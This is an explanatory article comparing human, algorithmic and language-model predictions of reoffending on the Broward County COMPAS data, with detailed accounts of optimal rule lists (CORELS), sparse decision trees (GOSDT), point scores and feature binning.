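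The algorithms' 89 per cent accuracy is no better than that of predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence, which is also right 89 per cent of the time. The result mainly shows that people overestimate how likely rare events are. This greatly lowers their accuracy, even if they have put the defendants in roughly the right order of risk.

The two LSI-R datasets give a better test of ranking. Adding the ten risk factors hardly changed accuracy, partly because so few people in these datasets were more likely than not to reoffend that "no" remained the best prediction for almost everyone. But the risk factors helped the logistic regression rank people better, while the participants' ranking barely improved.

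If an agency could supervise only half of its caseload, a random half would include about 50 per cent of the eventual reoffenders. In the probation data, the half that participants rated riskiest from the fuller descriptions contained 58 per cent. The half with the highest LSI-R scores contained 74 per cent, and the half with the highest logistic regression scores contained 80 per cent. In the midwestern data, the corresponding figures were closer together, at 57, 62 and 66 per cent.

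Dressel and Farid's team disputed the new results, according to Scientific American. But the two studies agree that, on the task they share, people given age, record and a few other facts do nearly as well as COMPAS. They disagree about how far that finding applies to courtrooms, where the information is messier and feedback is rare. On the original task and most of the new ones, the algorithm that did best against people was a logistic regression, one of the simplest standard models. The dispute therefore does not support the idea that accurate prediction needs a complex model.

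### Boosted trees and random forests

Researchers now have much stronger methods than the support vector machine used in 2018. Boosted trees have long been among the most accurate methods for ordinary tables of data.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests several standard models with seven features on the 5,278 black and white defendants in ProPublica's filtered file. Of these defendants, 47.1 per cent reoffended, so predicting that nobody reoffends would be 52.9 per cent accurate. Logistic regression, the simplest model, was the most accurate at 67.05 per cent, followed by boosted trees at 66.48 per cent and a random forest at 66.34 per cent. The accuracies span only 0.7 points, and a difference of half a point would be about 26 people even if the test covered all 5,278.

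*CAFP* (2026), which proposes a way to make predictions more even between groups, reports the same ranking, which is more informative here than the exact accuracy. Logistic regression was the most accurate at 66.62 per cent, with boosted trees and a random forest close behind.

These scores are almost the same as the 66.6 and 66.8 per cent that Dressel and Farid got from logistic regression in 2018. Eight years of newer methods have not visibly raised accuracy, though this could have several causes besides a true limit. Most of these figures also come from data that still include the extra reoffenders from ProPublica's cutoff mistake, but that should matter less when comparing models tested on the same people.

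### An AUC of 0.85

*tensorFM* (Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result than the rest. The best version of its model reached an AUC of 0.853, against 0.70 for COMPAS in Dressel and Farid's sample. The model was designed mainly to predict whether people will click on online adverts. It learns how features act in combination, for example whether youth matters more for people with many priors. The study used 5,856 people from the Broward data and held back 879 of them for the final test.

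The new model cannot be the main reason for the high score, because plain logistic regression scored 0.839 on the same test. Something in the data made the task much easier for every model, most likely the inputs. They include the offence date and time spent in jail, which can reveal too much about the outcome being predicted.

The comparison between the models is still somewhat useful. Their AUCs span 1.4 points (on a scale where 100 is perfect), with logistic regression at the bottom. An attention-based network and a cross network, two designs that borrow from deep learning, scored 84.1 and 84.3. In a test of 879 people, chance alone would typically move any one of these scores by more than a point. And if the inputs do reveal part of the outcome, the complex models may score slightly higher because they use that information more fully, which would not help a court.

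### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. To apply it to new data, a researcher gives it rows with known outcomes along with the rows to predict. The network then predicts the unknown outcomes in one pass, without further training.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the strongest such models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5. On 120 prediction tasks built from US census survey data, TabICLv2 averaged 77.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.4 per cent for boosted trees and 72.8 per cent for logistic regression. Complex models can gain several percentage points of accuracy when a dataset contains patterns that a weighted sum misses.

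The lead was smaller on a second set of 12 tasks, one of which used the Broward data. TabICLv2 averaged 79.6 per cent, logistic regression 78.4 per cent and boosted trees 78.0 per cent. The average AUCs were 0.829 for TabICLv2 and 0.803 for the other two. The other 11 tasks concern incomes, loans, hospital readmissions, bar exams and photographs of celebrities, so these averages are very weak evidence about predicting reoffending, and the foundation models may have gained a point or nothing on the Broward task.

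*A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) reports that an earlier model in the same family scored 71.05 per cent on a dataset called "compass". The OpenML file with 16,644 rows has the same name, repeats people and includes COMPAS scores among its inputs. If the paper used that file, the score is not comparable with the 67 per cent that logistic regression scored on other versions. Duplicates would also especially help this kind of model, because it can use the rows with known outcomes while making each prediction.

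### Language models

Language models can attempt the task from a written description, without being fitted to past cases. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave Dressel and Farid's 1,000 descriptions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, all now well behind the leading models. None did better than people or COMPAS. The best came close to COMPAS, but only when the description included race. All three predicted reoffending too often, as participants in the 2020 study did for violent crime.

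Adding a photograph also improved the models' accuracy, although it should not have mattered, because the photographs came from a research database and showed people other than the defendants. Mallari and colleagues think that the presence of any image changed how the models responded. Adding COMPAS scores or human predictions to the prompt also raised accuracy, in some cases above that of people, but the models were then no longer predicting from the case facts alone.

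*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026) compares language models with conventional models on several datasets. On the Broward data, a language model prompted without worked examples was 64.2 per cent accurate, and the conventional default model was 64.6 per cent accurate. The paper predates the strongest language models now available, so a newer model might do better. A good score would need careful checking, though, because the Broward records have been public since 2016 and a language model may have been trained on them.

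The language model trailed the conventional one by 8.1 points in predicting whether someone had a high income, and by 3.4 points on credit data. On the Broward data the gap was only 0.4 points, so fitting a model to thousands of local records added almost nothing to what a language model could guess from a description.

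## Rule lists, sparse trees and point scores

Dressel and Farid's regression on age and prior offences matched COMPAS's accuracy, but a court clerk would need a calculator to apply it. Rule lists, small decision trees and point scores are easier to use, and some are short enough to memorise. For several of these model types, researchers have written algorithms that can prove when they have found the best model for a given dataset.

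### What makes a model interpretable

In risk scoring, a model is interpretable if a person can follow every step from the recorded facts about a defendant to the prediction and redo them by hand. The inputs have to mean something to the reader, as age and prior offences do, and the steps have to be few enough to work through in a few minutes. There is no exact limit on length, but it lies somewhere between a list of four rules and a tree with 500 branches.

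Publishing a complex model does not make it interpretable. If a court published an entire random forest, a defence lawyer could rerun it to check the reported output, but could not tell from reading it why it made a particular prediction.

*Sparse Neural Additive Model* contrasts interpretable models with methods for explaining a black box after it has been built, such as Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. Such explanations can be wrong about the model they describe. If a rule list fitted to COMPAS ratings matches them for 90 per cent of defendants, then for the other 10 per cent it explains a rating that COMPAS did not give. This mismatch could not arise if a court used the rule list itself to make predictions, because the list would be the only model.

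### A rule list for Broward County

In a rule list, the first rule that applies to a person gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list for a set of data. On the Broward data it found this one:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
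2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

A man of 20 with no prior offences meets rule 1, so the list predicts that he will reoffend, regardless of anything else about him. It predicts that a woman of 34 with three priors will not reoffend. She is too old for rules 1 and 2, and rule 3 requires more than three priors, so a fourth would change her prediction.

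The order of the first three rules makes no difference, because they all predict reoffending. The list flags anyone who meets at least one of the three conditions. Order matters in lists that mix "yes" and "no" predictions, since an early rule can predict "no" for someone a later rule would have flagged.

The list also flags a woman of 21 with three priors but not a woman of 19 with the same record, because rule 1 covers only men and rule 2 starts at age 21. The younger woman is unlikely to be the lower risk of the two. This oddity arises because CORELS gives up some accuracy to keep the list short.

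### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS works with yes-or-no conditions. Angelino and colleagues cut age, prior offences and juvenile record into bands and combined the bands in pairs, which gave about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". CORELS then looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = error + λ × number of rules

Error is the share of training cases that the list misclassifies. The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule, not counting the final "otherwise". Angelino and colleagues mostly set it to 0.005 on the Broward data, where each training set had 6,217 people. Each rule therefore adds the same penalty as 0.005 × 6,217, or about 31, wrong predictions, so a rule is worth including only if it reduces the list's mistakes by at least 32.

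This explains the list's prediction for the 19-year-old woman. Adding a rule for people aged 18 to 20 with two or three priors would affect only women, since rule 1 already covers the men. CORELS proved that the list was optimal, so such a rule could not have corrected more than 31 mistakes in the training data, probably because there were too few young women with records like hers. The list can omit a rule for any small group for the same reason, even if the group's pattern of reoffending is real.

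A larger λ gives shorter lists:

| λ | Mistakes a rule must correct | Lists that CORELS found in ten training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 125 | One rule in all ten: flag anyone with more than three priors |
| 0.01 | 63 | Two or three rules |
| 0.005 | 32 | Three or four rules |

Checking every possible list would take too long. With 122 conditions, there are about 25 billion lists of up to five rules and about 5 × 10²⁰ of up to ten. CORELS instead builds lists one rule at a time and uses branch and bound, a method for discarding groups of lists without checking each one.

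The method works because the first rule that applies to a person settles that person's prediction. If the opening rules of a list misclassify someone, no later rule can correct the mistake. So for every list that starts with the same opening,

R ≥ (mistakes by the opening rules ÷ number of training cases) + λ × number of opening rules

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and makes 2,080 mistakes. The penalty for its three rules is equivalent to another 93 mistakes, for a total of 2,173. CORELS then checks an opening of two rules that misclassify 2,150 people. The penalty for two rules adds 62, bringing the total to 2,212, which is worse than the current best even if the rest of the list makes no mistakes. CORELS can discard every list that begins with these two rules, including about 1.7 million lists of three to five rules.

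CORELS also narrows the search by ignoring any rule that applies to fewer than 32 people, because such a rule could not correct enough mistakes. When several openings contain the same rules in different orders, it keeps only the best one. The most useful shortcut on the Broward data counts the mistakes that every model must make on people with identical features but different outcomes.

With these shortcuts, CORELS evaluated about 28 million openings. It typically found the best list within about a second and took about a minute to rule out all the others. Angelino and colleagues estimate that the same search would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from 1984. CART, still a standard method for building decision trees, dates from that year. It picks the best first question, then the best next question on each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. This is fast, but the user can't tell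 whether a much better tree exists.

### What the certificate guarantees

Once CORELS has examined or discarded every candidate, it has proved that no list made from the same conditions has a lower R on the same training data than the best one found. This proof, called the certificate of optimality, is mainly useful for interpreting failure. If the best rule list did much worse than a random forest, researchers could rule out a poor search and attribute the gap to the conditions, the penalty or the limits of rule lists.

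The certificate covers only the training data, and a slightly different sample can have a different best list. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share about eight-ninths of their people. Yet with λ at 0.01, the lists that CORELS proved best for each of the ten training sets used three different sets of rules. All ten lists flagged people with more than three priors. Five also flagged men with a juvenile record, three instead flagged men aged 18 to 20, and two were the three-rule list above.

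The proof also applies only to the objective R, which, like accuracy, treats wrongly flagging someone and missing a reoffender as equally bad. Angelino and colleagues warn against using these lists to make policy, because the lists don't account for some errors being worse than others and don't show what causes reoffending.

### The comparison with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS by ten-fold cross-validation on 6,907 people from ProPublica's two-year file. Its rule lists were 66.5 per cent accurate on average, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS on the same people. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 54 per cent accurate.

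CORELS and COMPAS can fairly be considered tied in accuracy. CORELS's half-point lead amounts to about 35 people out of 6,907. Accuracy varied far more between test groups, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points for CORELS and 1.9 for COMPAS. CORELS also had the advantage of learning from Broward defendants.

The same experiment included eight other algorithms, among them logistic regression, CART, a random forest and AdaBoost, a form of boosting. Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This result is more relevant to the choice between simple and complex models than the tie with COMPAS. But the other algorithms also used yes-or-no features, mostly with default settings. The random forest did not have each defendant's exact age or number of priors, so the result does not show how accurate it would have been with them.

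When Angelino and colleagues limited CORELS to age and prior offences, it found the same list in all ten rounds. The list predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three priors and anyone under 25 with two or three, and its accuracy was again close to that of COMPAS. They see Dressel and Farid's later two-feature regression as confirming this result.

Angelino and colleagues conclude that the COMPAS questionnaire did not improve accuracy and that "it is not clear what value COMPAS scores possess". The evidence supports both conclusions for yes-or-no predictions of new charges in Broward County. But an agency that needs to rank people would lose detail by switching from COMPAS's ten risk levels to the rule list, which only divides defendants into two groups.

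### Errors by race

The rule lists and COMPAS also made similar errors by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, both flagged a larger share of black people than of white people, and among those who did, both missed a larger share of white people. ProPublica called COMPAS biased because of this pattern, but the rule lists use only age, sex and criminal record.

On average, black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Angelino and colleagues suggest that these differences could explain the pattern in both models. For example, if 30 per cent of black non-reoffenders and 15 per cent of white non-reoffenders had more than three past crimes, a rule that flagged everyone with more than three would have false positive rates of 30 and 15 per cent, even though it applied the same threshold to everyone.

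CORELS could also use race, but none of the optimal lists included it. Once age and criminal record were available, no rule about race corrected enough mistakes to justify the penalty for adding a rule. Leaving out race does not make the lists fair, because a count of past offences still reflects any racial differences in policing.

Similar error rates also don't prove that COMPAS works the same way as the rule lists, because two models can have the same rates while flagging different people. Only someone who knows the COMPAS formula could check whether it does. With a rule list, critics can see which rule produces a disparity and argue about whether a court should use that rule.

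### From lists to trees

A rule list is a lopsided decision tree in which each rule either gives a prediction or passes the person on to the next rule. In a general decision tree, both answers to a question can lead to further questions. For example, a tree could first split people by number of prior offences, then split those with few by age and those with many by juvenile record.

GOSDT, the algorithm in Lin and colleagues' paper on sparse trees, searches this larger set of models. Its objective resembles that of CORELS, but the penalty applies to each leaf, meaning each endpoint where the tree gives a prediction:

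R = error + λ × number of leaves

The two-feature list above has four leaves when redrawn as a tree. The tree first predicts reoffending for people with more than three priors. It then predicts no reoffending for everyone else aged 25 or over. Among younger people, it predicts reoffending for those with two or three priors and no reoffending for those with fewer.

Once the first question has split people into two groups, the best subtree for one group does not depend on the other, so GOSDT searches for each separately. If each group had 1,000 possible subtrees, they could combine into a million trees, but finding the best pair would require comparing only 2,000 subtrees. GOSDT does the same for every smaller group. It also reuses results when different sequences of questions lead to the same people. Splitting by sex and then age produces the same group of men under 21 as splitting by age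 and then sex, so GOSDT finds the best subtree for that group only once.

For each group, GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower limit on the best subtree's total penalty, which counts both mistakes and leaves. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 500 reoffended. Predicting "no" for everyone makes 200 mistakes, so the best subtree's penalty is at most 200 mistakes plus one leaf. If at least 170 mistakes are unavoidable because people with identical features had different outcomes, more questions could correct at most 30. With λ at 0.005 and 6,907 people, each extra leaf adds as much penalty as about 35 mistakes, so no further question is worthwhile and GOSDT can stop there. If only 140 mistakes were unavoidable, it would keep searching.

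Lin and colleagues ran GOSDT on their 6,907-person version of the Broward data, along with several other datasets. GOSDT typically did very well on the training data for a given number of leaves, but its lead sometimes disappeared on test data, especially where CART had found a nearly optimal tree. CART and CORELS had tied on the Broward data in the earlier experiment, so a better search had little accuracy to gain. GOSDT does, however, provide proof that CART has not missed a much better small tree.

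GOSDT can also optimise measures other than plain accuracy. A court that considers missing a reoffender twice as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would not reoffend, or the reverse, can build that weight into the objective. GOSDT can optimise the AUC directly too, which suits an agency that wants to rank people by risk.

### Point scores

A point score assigns whole-number points to a few facts and bases the prediction on the total. The two-feature rule list converts exactly into one:

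| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or three prior offences | 1 |
| More than three prior offences | 2 |
| Under 25 | 1 |

The score flags anyone with two or more points. A man of 22 with two priors has two points, so he is predicted to reoffend. At 30, with the same record, he would have one point and be predicted not to reoffend. The score gives everyone the same prediction as the rule list, so its accuracy is the same. But the total also ranks people from 0 to 3, and a court could raise the cutoff to 3 if it wanted to flag fewer people who would not reoffend.

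One way to build a point score is to fit a regression and round its weights. Angelino and colleagues describe such a score, which other researchers built from New York police records to predict whether a person stopped by police has a weapon. Those researchers cut a regression from 7,705 variables to three and rounded the weights to 3, 1 and 1. The method is simple, but rounding can reduce accuracy, and totals from 0 to 5 allow few cutoffs.

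SLIM and RiskSLIM, two methods by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, choose whole-number points directly. SLIM chooses them to minimize mistakes plus a penalty for each feature used. RiskSLIM fits them so that each total corresponds to a probability of reoffending. Rudin also co-wrote the papers on CORELS and GOSDT, so much of the evidence for simple models on the Broward data comes from her and her coauthors. Dressel and Farid's work is a useful independent check.

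American courts already use a public point score with nine factors, the Arnold Foundation's Public Safety Assessment. Angelino and colleagues report that even this short calculation has been done wrong in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. They argue that COMPAS is more prone to such errors because it requires over 130 answers, many of which staff may be unable to verify. A model that used only electronic records could avoid many of these mistakes.

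### Additive models

A point score is one of the simplest additive models. In general, an additive model has the form

risk = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior offences) + …

Each f is a curve showing how much one feature raises or lowers the risk. The total is usually in log-odds, where zero means a probability of 50 per cent and higher totals mean higher probabilities.

Suppose a model for Broward defendants, with invented numbers, has a constant of −0.2. Its age curve adds 0.9 at age 19 and subtracts 0.7 at age 50, and its curve for prior offences adds 0.3 for three priors. A 19-year-old with three priors gets a total of 1.0, which corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of reoffending. A 50-year-old with the same record gets −0.6, or 35 per cent. A real model's predictions are calculated in the same way.

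The main kinds of additive model differ in how they produce their curves. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. Explainable boosting machines build curves from small trees, and neural additive models use a separate neural network for each feature. Sparse neural additive models add a penalty that can remove a feature's entire network. A graph can show each curve in full, so nobody has to read the networks.

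No additive model based on age, sex and priors could reproduce the three-rule list's odd treatment of young women. The list flags a man with no priors at 19 but not at 21, so an additive model would have to add more to the risk score for being 19 than for being 21. The list also flags a woman with three priors at 21 but not at 19, which would require the opposite. An additive model cannot do both, because each age adds the same amount whatever the person's sex or record. This prevents some anomalies, but the model could also miss a real pattern in which age matters more for people with certain records.

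### Falling trees

Some agencies mainly need to identify the riskiest people quickly. A falling rule list helps them do this by ordering groups from highest risk to lowest. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to trees.

Suppose a falling rule list begins with people who have more than three priors, 65 per cent of whom reoffend. No later group may have a rate above 65 per cent. If 70 per cent of some group of young men reoffend, they must come earlier in the list or be combined with other people. A falling tree is less restricted. When one answer leads straight to a prediction and the other leads to more questions, the people who get the immediate prediction must have at least as high a risk as every group further down. When both answers lead to more questions, the restriction applies to each side separately.

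GRAVITree, the algorithm that finds these trees, adds a penalty for every question where both answers lead to further questions. The penalty can be set high to produce rule lists or low to allow fuller trees. GRAVITree returns all the models close to the best one, so an agency can choose among them.

On the Broward data, falling trees misclassified 33.1 per cent of test cases, compared with 34.9 per cent for falling rule lists. Ordinary sparse trees, which Babbar and colleagues found with another program, TreeFARMS, misclassified 33.0 per cent, so the falling order added almost no error. Each figure is an average over the near-best models of its kind and over five random splits of the data. Results typically varied by about 1.3 points between splits, so the gap between falling trees and falling rule lists is only weak evidence that branching helps.

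On the COMPAS data, falling trees needed an average of 2.98 questions to reach a prediction for reoffenders, compared with 2.70 for ordinary trees, although they needed fewer than ordinary trees on many of the other datasets. The falling trees missed slightly fewer reoffenders, 37.9 per cent against 38.8, but that difference is well within the variation between splits.

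## Hand-picked features and their conversion to yes-or-no form

Before fitting a model to the Broward data, researchers must decide which of the file's 53 columns it may use. Those who work with rule lists and small trees usually also replace each number with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 21. Both steps discard information, and if much of it was useful, a simple model might match a random forest only because the researchers had withheld the same facts from both.

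### How many features a model needs

Age and number of priors account for almost all the accuracy that models have reached on these records. Dressel and Farid's logistic regression did no better with seven features than with these two alone. CORELS still matched COMPAS when Angelino and colleagues limited it to the same two, so sex, the third feature in its best rule list, adds little.

One reason is that the features overlap. CORELS chose a rule for men with a juvenile record on some training sets and a rule for men aged 18 to 20 in its place on others, so the two rules evidently corrected about the same number of mistakes.

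Another reason is that a feature affects accuracy only when it switches someone's prediction between yes and no. Suppose 40 per cent of a group of defendants reoffend, and the severity of the current charge divides them into one half in which 35 per cent reoffend and another in which 45 per cent do. The best prediction for both halves is still "no", so accuracy stays the same. But the halves differ in risk, so the feature would improve the AUC. The near-tie in accuracy between two features and seven therefore doesn't show whether the other five would help an agency that ranks people by risk.

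The file also lacks most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, such as those about work, friends and drug use, so testing different sets of its columns cannot show whether those answers would improve predictions.

### Why exact methods need yes-or-no inputs

Every question in a decision tree of this kind has a yes-or-no answer, even if the tree was fitted to exact ages. CART generates its own questions by sorting people by age, trying a cut in every gap between neighbouring ages, and keeping the best one. This is practical because CART never revises an earlier choice. CORELS and GOSDT have to test each question in combination with all the others until they can rule it out, so they start from a fixed list.

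A fixed list also makes the arithmetic fast. The computer stores the answers to each question as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per defendant. To find the men under 21, it compares the string for "male" with the string for "under 21" and keeps the places where both have a one. An ordinary processor can check 64 defendants in one step, so 6,907 defendants take about 108 steps.

The proof of optimality then covers only trees built from the questions on the list. If none of those questions separates a 26-year-old from a 45-year-old, GOSDT can prove that its tree is the best available even though its search included no trees that split between those ages.

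### Bands set by hand

For their 6,907-person file, Lin and colleagues took 12 yes-or-no features from an earlier tree algorithm, OSDT. One feature records sex, and the other 11 describe age, prior offences and juvenile record:

| Fact | Groups | People whom the features treat as identical |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–20, 21–22, 23–25, 26–45, over 45 | A 26-year-old and a 45-year-old |
| Prior offences | 0, 1, 2–3, more than 3 | Someone with 4 priors and someone with 20 |
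| Juvenile record | None or some, asked separately about felonies, misdemeanours and juvenile crimes | Someone with one juvenile felony and someone with five |

These features can distinguish at most 320 kinds of defendant (two sexes, five age bands, four bands of priors and eight combinations of juvenile answers). Any model that uses only these features has to give the same prediction to everyone of the same kind, which limits its accuracy.

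Three of the four age cuts come at 26 or below. That makes sense if risk falls quickly in the early twenties and slowly afterwards. But the next band covers twenty years, and a regression on exact age would usually give a 26-year-old a clearly higher risk than a 45-year-old with the same record.

The narrow bands are also less precise than they look, because the file overstates ages by a year or more. Someone the file puts in the 21–22 band was between 18 and 21 when scored, an error as large as the band itself.

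Banding age can help some models. A logistic regression on exact age changes the log-odds by the same amount for each additional year. With age bands, it can give each band its own weight, so the predicted risk can drop steeply at 21 and level off after 26. A random forest could already find such a pattern in the exact ages, so banding only removes detail. Yes-or-no inputs can therefore narrow the accuracy gap between simple and complex models by improving some simple models and limiting complex ones.

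### Quantiles and complete sets of cuts

Researchers can also cut each feature so that the groups are of equal size. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent method that makes three such cuts per feature, with about a quarter of the people in each group. This requires no knowledge of crime, but the cuts fall where there are many people, which may not be where risk changes. If a quarter of defendants were under 25, the lowest cut would be at 25, and no rule could single out people under 21. Two of the three rules on the CORELS list depend on cuts at 21 or 23.

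Features that are zero for most people cause a different problem. If at least three-quarters of defendants have no juvenile felonies, all three cuts fall at zero and produce the same yes-or-no feature, whether the defendant has any juvenile felonies.

To keep all the information in a numeric feature, researchers must place a cut between every pair of neighbouring values. A feature with k different values needs k − 1 cuts, so ages from 18 to 70 would need 52. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) converted seven features of 6,907 people in this way and got 134 yes-or-no features. Lin and colleagues got 85 from their 5,020-person file and 647 from a larger file with 22 features.

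The number of possible trees then grows very quickly. A tree is either a single prediction or a first question followed by a smaller tree on each side. With M yes-or-no features and at most d questions in a row, this gives

trees(M, d) = 1 + M × trees(M − 1, d − 1)²

where a tree with no questions counts as one. With 20 features and up to four questions in a row, the formula gives about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees, the figure that Heile and colleagues quote. For the Broward files it gives:

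| Yes-or-no features | How researchers made them | Possible trees with up to four questions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Bands set by hand | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 85 | Every cut, 5,020-person file | 6.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 134 | Every cut, seven features of 6,907 people | 6.6 × 10³¹ |
| 647 | Every cut, 22-feature file | 1.4 × 10⁴² |

Some of these trees are pointless, such as one that checks whether a defendant is under 30 after a check has shown he is under 21. GOSDT also rules out most trees without checking them one by one. It reuses work between neighbouring cuts, since a cut at 30 and a cut at 31 send nearly the same people each way. Even so, Lin and colleagues found that running time grew roughly factorially with the number of features, so each added feature multiplied the time by more than the one before. Running time grew much more slowly with the number of people, rising only logarithmically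 on the 5,020-person file.

### A shortcut that can miss the best tree

DL8.5 and BinOCT, two other algorithms that search for optimal trees, reduce the number of cuts with a shortcut that Lin and colleagues call bucketization. It sorts people by a feature and removes every cut between two neighbours with the same outcome. This is harmless for a tree with only one question, because if the best cut falls within a run of reoffenders, moving it to one end of the run puts them all on the same side without adding mistakes.

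It can do harm when more questions follow. Here are seven invented defendants:

| Age | Prior offences | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | No |
| 24 | 2 | Yes |
| 28 | 0 | No |
| 32 | 5 | Yes |
| 36 | 0 | Yes |
| 40 | 5 | No |
| 44 | 2 | Yes |

The best tree with at most two yes-or-no tests per person first splits the seven defendants by whether they are over 34. It then predicts reoffending for the four younger defendants if they have any priors, and for the three older ones if they have fewer than five. Its predictions are correct for all seven defendants.

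Bucketization removes the cut at 34 because the 32-year-old and the 36-year-old both reoffended. But their records are of opposite kinds, and the tree must separate them to apply a different second split to each. With the remaining cuts, no tree of this size gets more than six right.

Lin and colleagues use a larger artificial dataset with two features to prove that bucketization can reduce accuracy. The best tree is 93.5 per cent accurate without bucketization and 92.2 per cent accurate with it. BinOCT, DL8.5 and GOSDT all found the same two figures, and since each proves that its tree is optimal, a poor search cannot explain the gap. Lin and colleagues expect larger losses with more features, but they have not proved this.

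On the Broward data, bucketization would probably do little harm and save little time. The file gives ages in whole years, and at almost every age some people reoffended and others did not, so bucketization would remove few cuts. McTavish and colleagues rejected it because it keeps too many cuts to make the search fast.

### Cuts taken from boosted trees

McTavish and colleagues use a complex model to choose the questions for a simple one:

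1. Fit boosted trees to the exact numbers.
2. Collect every cut that any of the trees uses.
3. Remove the least important cut and refit the boosted trees with the remaining ones.
4. Repeat until the boosted trees become less accurate on the training data.

The exact search then uses only the remaining cuts. A boosted model of 40 one-question trees supplies at most 40 cuts, and usually fewer because some are duplicates.

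The reasoning is that the boosted model has already reached the accuracy that the small tree is meant to match, so its cuts must be sufficient in some combination. McTavish and colleagues prove a limit on how far the best small tree can fall short of it on the training data:

tree's error − boosted model's error ≤ λ × (L − number of leaves in the tree)

Here λ is the penalty per leaf, and L is the number of leaves in the smallest single tree that makes the same predictions as the boosted model fitted to the reduced set of cuts. If L is 40, λ is 0.001 and the best small tree has 9 leaves, that tree's error can be at most 3.1 percentage points higher than the boosted model's. This guarantee is weak for the Broward data, where most rival models are within a point or two of each other, and it does not apply to new defendants.

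The method also depends on a good boosted model. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking spirals, a boosted model of 40 one-question trees was only 75 per cent accurate, and some of the trees built from its cuts were worse than those found without the shortcut. McTavish and colleagues also took cuts from an explainable boosting machine, an additive model, at sudden jumps in its curves. Small trees built from those cuts also did well, but cuts from boosted trees gave better accuracy on the training data.

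### What the conversion costs on the Broward data

McTavish and colleagues tested GOSDT and DL8.5 on data for the 6,907 people, first with all 134 cuts and then with reduced sets taken from different boosted models. (They call this dataset COMPAS and use "Broward" for a separate set of 1,954 people.) They limited each tree to five questions on any path and each search to 30 minutes, and they averaged accuracy over five-fold cross-validation.

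| Algorithm | Source of the cuts | Average time | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOSDT | 40 one-question trees | 1 second | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| GOSDT | 30 trees, two levels deep | 18 seconds | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| GOSDT | 20 trees, three levels deep | 35 seconds | 68.8% | 68.0% |
| GOSDT | All 134 | Unfinished at 30 minutes | 66.8% | 65.7% |
| DL8.5 | 40 one-question trees | 2 seconds | 68.8% | 67.7% |
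| DL8.5 | 30 trees, two levels deep | 26 seconds | 69.6% | 67.6% |
| DL8.5 | 20 trees, three levels deep | 71 seconds | 69.7% | 67.9% |
| DL8.5 | All 134 | Unfinished at 30 minutes | 69.9% | 67.1% |

GOSDT's accuracy is about two points lower with all 134 cuts than with the reduced sets because the search was stopped early. GOSDT can build any tree from the full set that it can build from a reduced set, so a finished search would have found a tree at least as good on the training data. The lower figures therefore do not measure how much accuracy is lost in the conversion to yes-or-no features.

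The DL8.5 results are more useful, although its search with all the cuts did not finish either. DL8.5 fit the training data best with all 134 cuts, but the resulting tree is almost three points less accurate on new people. Finer cuts gave it more chances to fit accidents in the sample, and it has no penalty per leaf to limit this. Its test accuracies are all within a point of each other, which is less than the typical variation of about 1.6 points between test groups. Using a few dozen well-placed cuts instead of the complete set therefore seems to cause no measurable loss of accuracy.

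The hand-set bands may lose a little more. The CORELS rule lists, which use them, were 66.5 per cent accurate on 6,907 people, compared with up to 68.1 per cent for GOSDT with cuts from boosted trees. But the 1.6-point difference could also come from other differences between the methods. GOSDT had the severity of the charge as an extra input, built trees instead of lists, and allowed larger models because its penalty was 0.001 per leaf, compared with 0.005 per rule in CORELS.

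McTavish and colleagues print some of the trees for one of their five test groups, which allows a rough adjustment for tree size. In that group, a nine-leaf tree was 69.6 per cent accurate, about 1.5 points above the average for its settings, so the group was easier than usual to predict. A five-leaf tree, found with a penalty of 0.005, was 68.7 per cent accurate in the same group. Subtracting the same 1.5 points suggests an average of about 67.2 per cent. On this estimate, the hand-set bands lower accuracy by less than one percentage point when the models are equally small, and some of that may be due to the other differences.

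CORELS tied with eight other methods in accuracy, but all nine used yes-or-no inputs, so the tie doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by grouping numbers into ranges. A direct test would run the same random forest twice on the same people, once with the 12 yes-or-no features and once with the original numbers.

McTavish and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing their small trees with a boosted model of 100 trees fitted to the original data, before any reduction in the cuts. On the Broward data, some of the small trees were more accurate than the boosted model on new people, even though the boosted model was given all the information the small trees had, in at least as much detail.

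### Trees built from exact numbers

Newer algorithms can search for optimal trees without a fixed list of bands. One of them, ArborEnum, which Heile and colleagues introduced in 2026, finds every tree whose combined error and size are close to the best. It saves time by using the numerical order of ages and counts.

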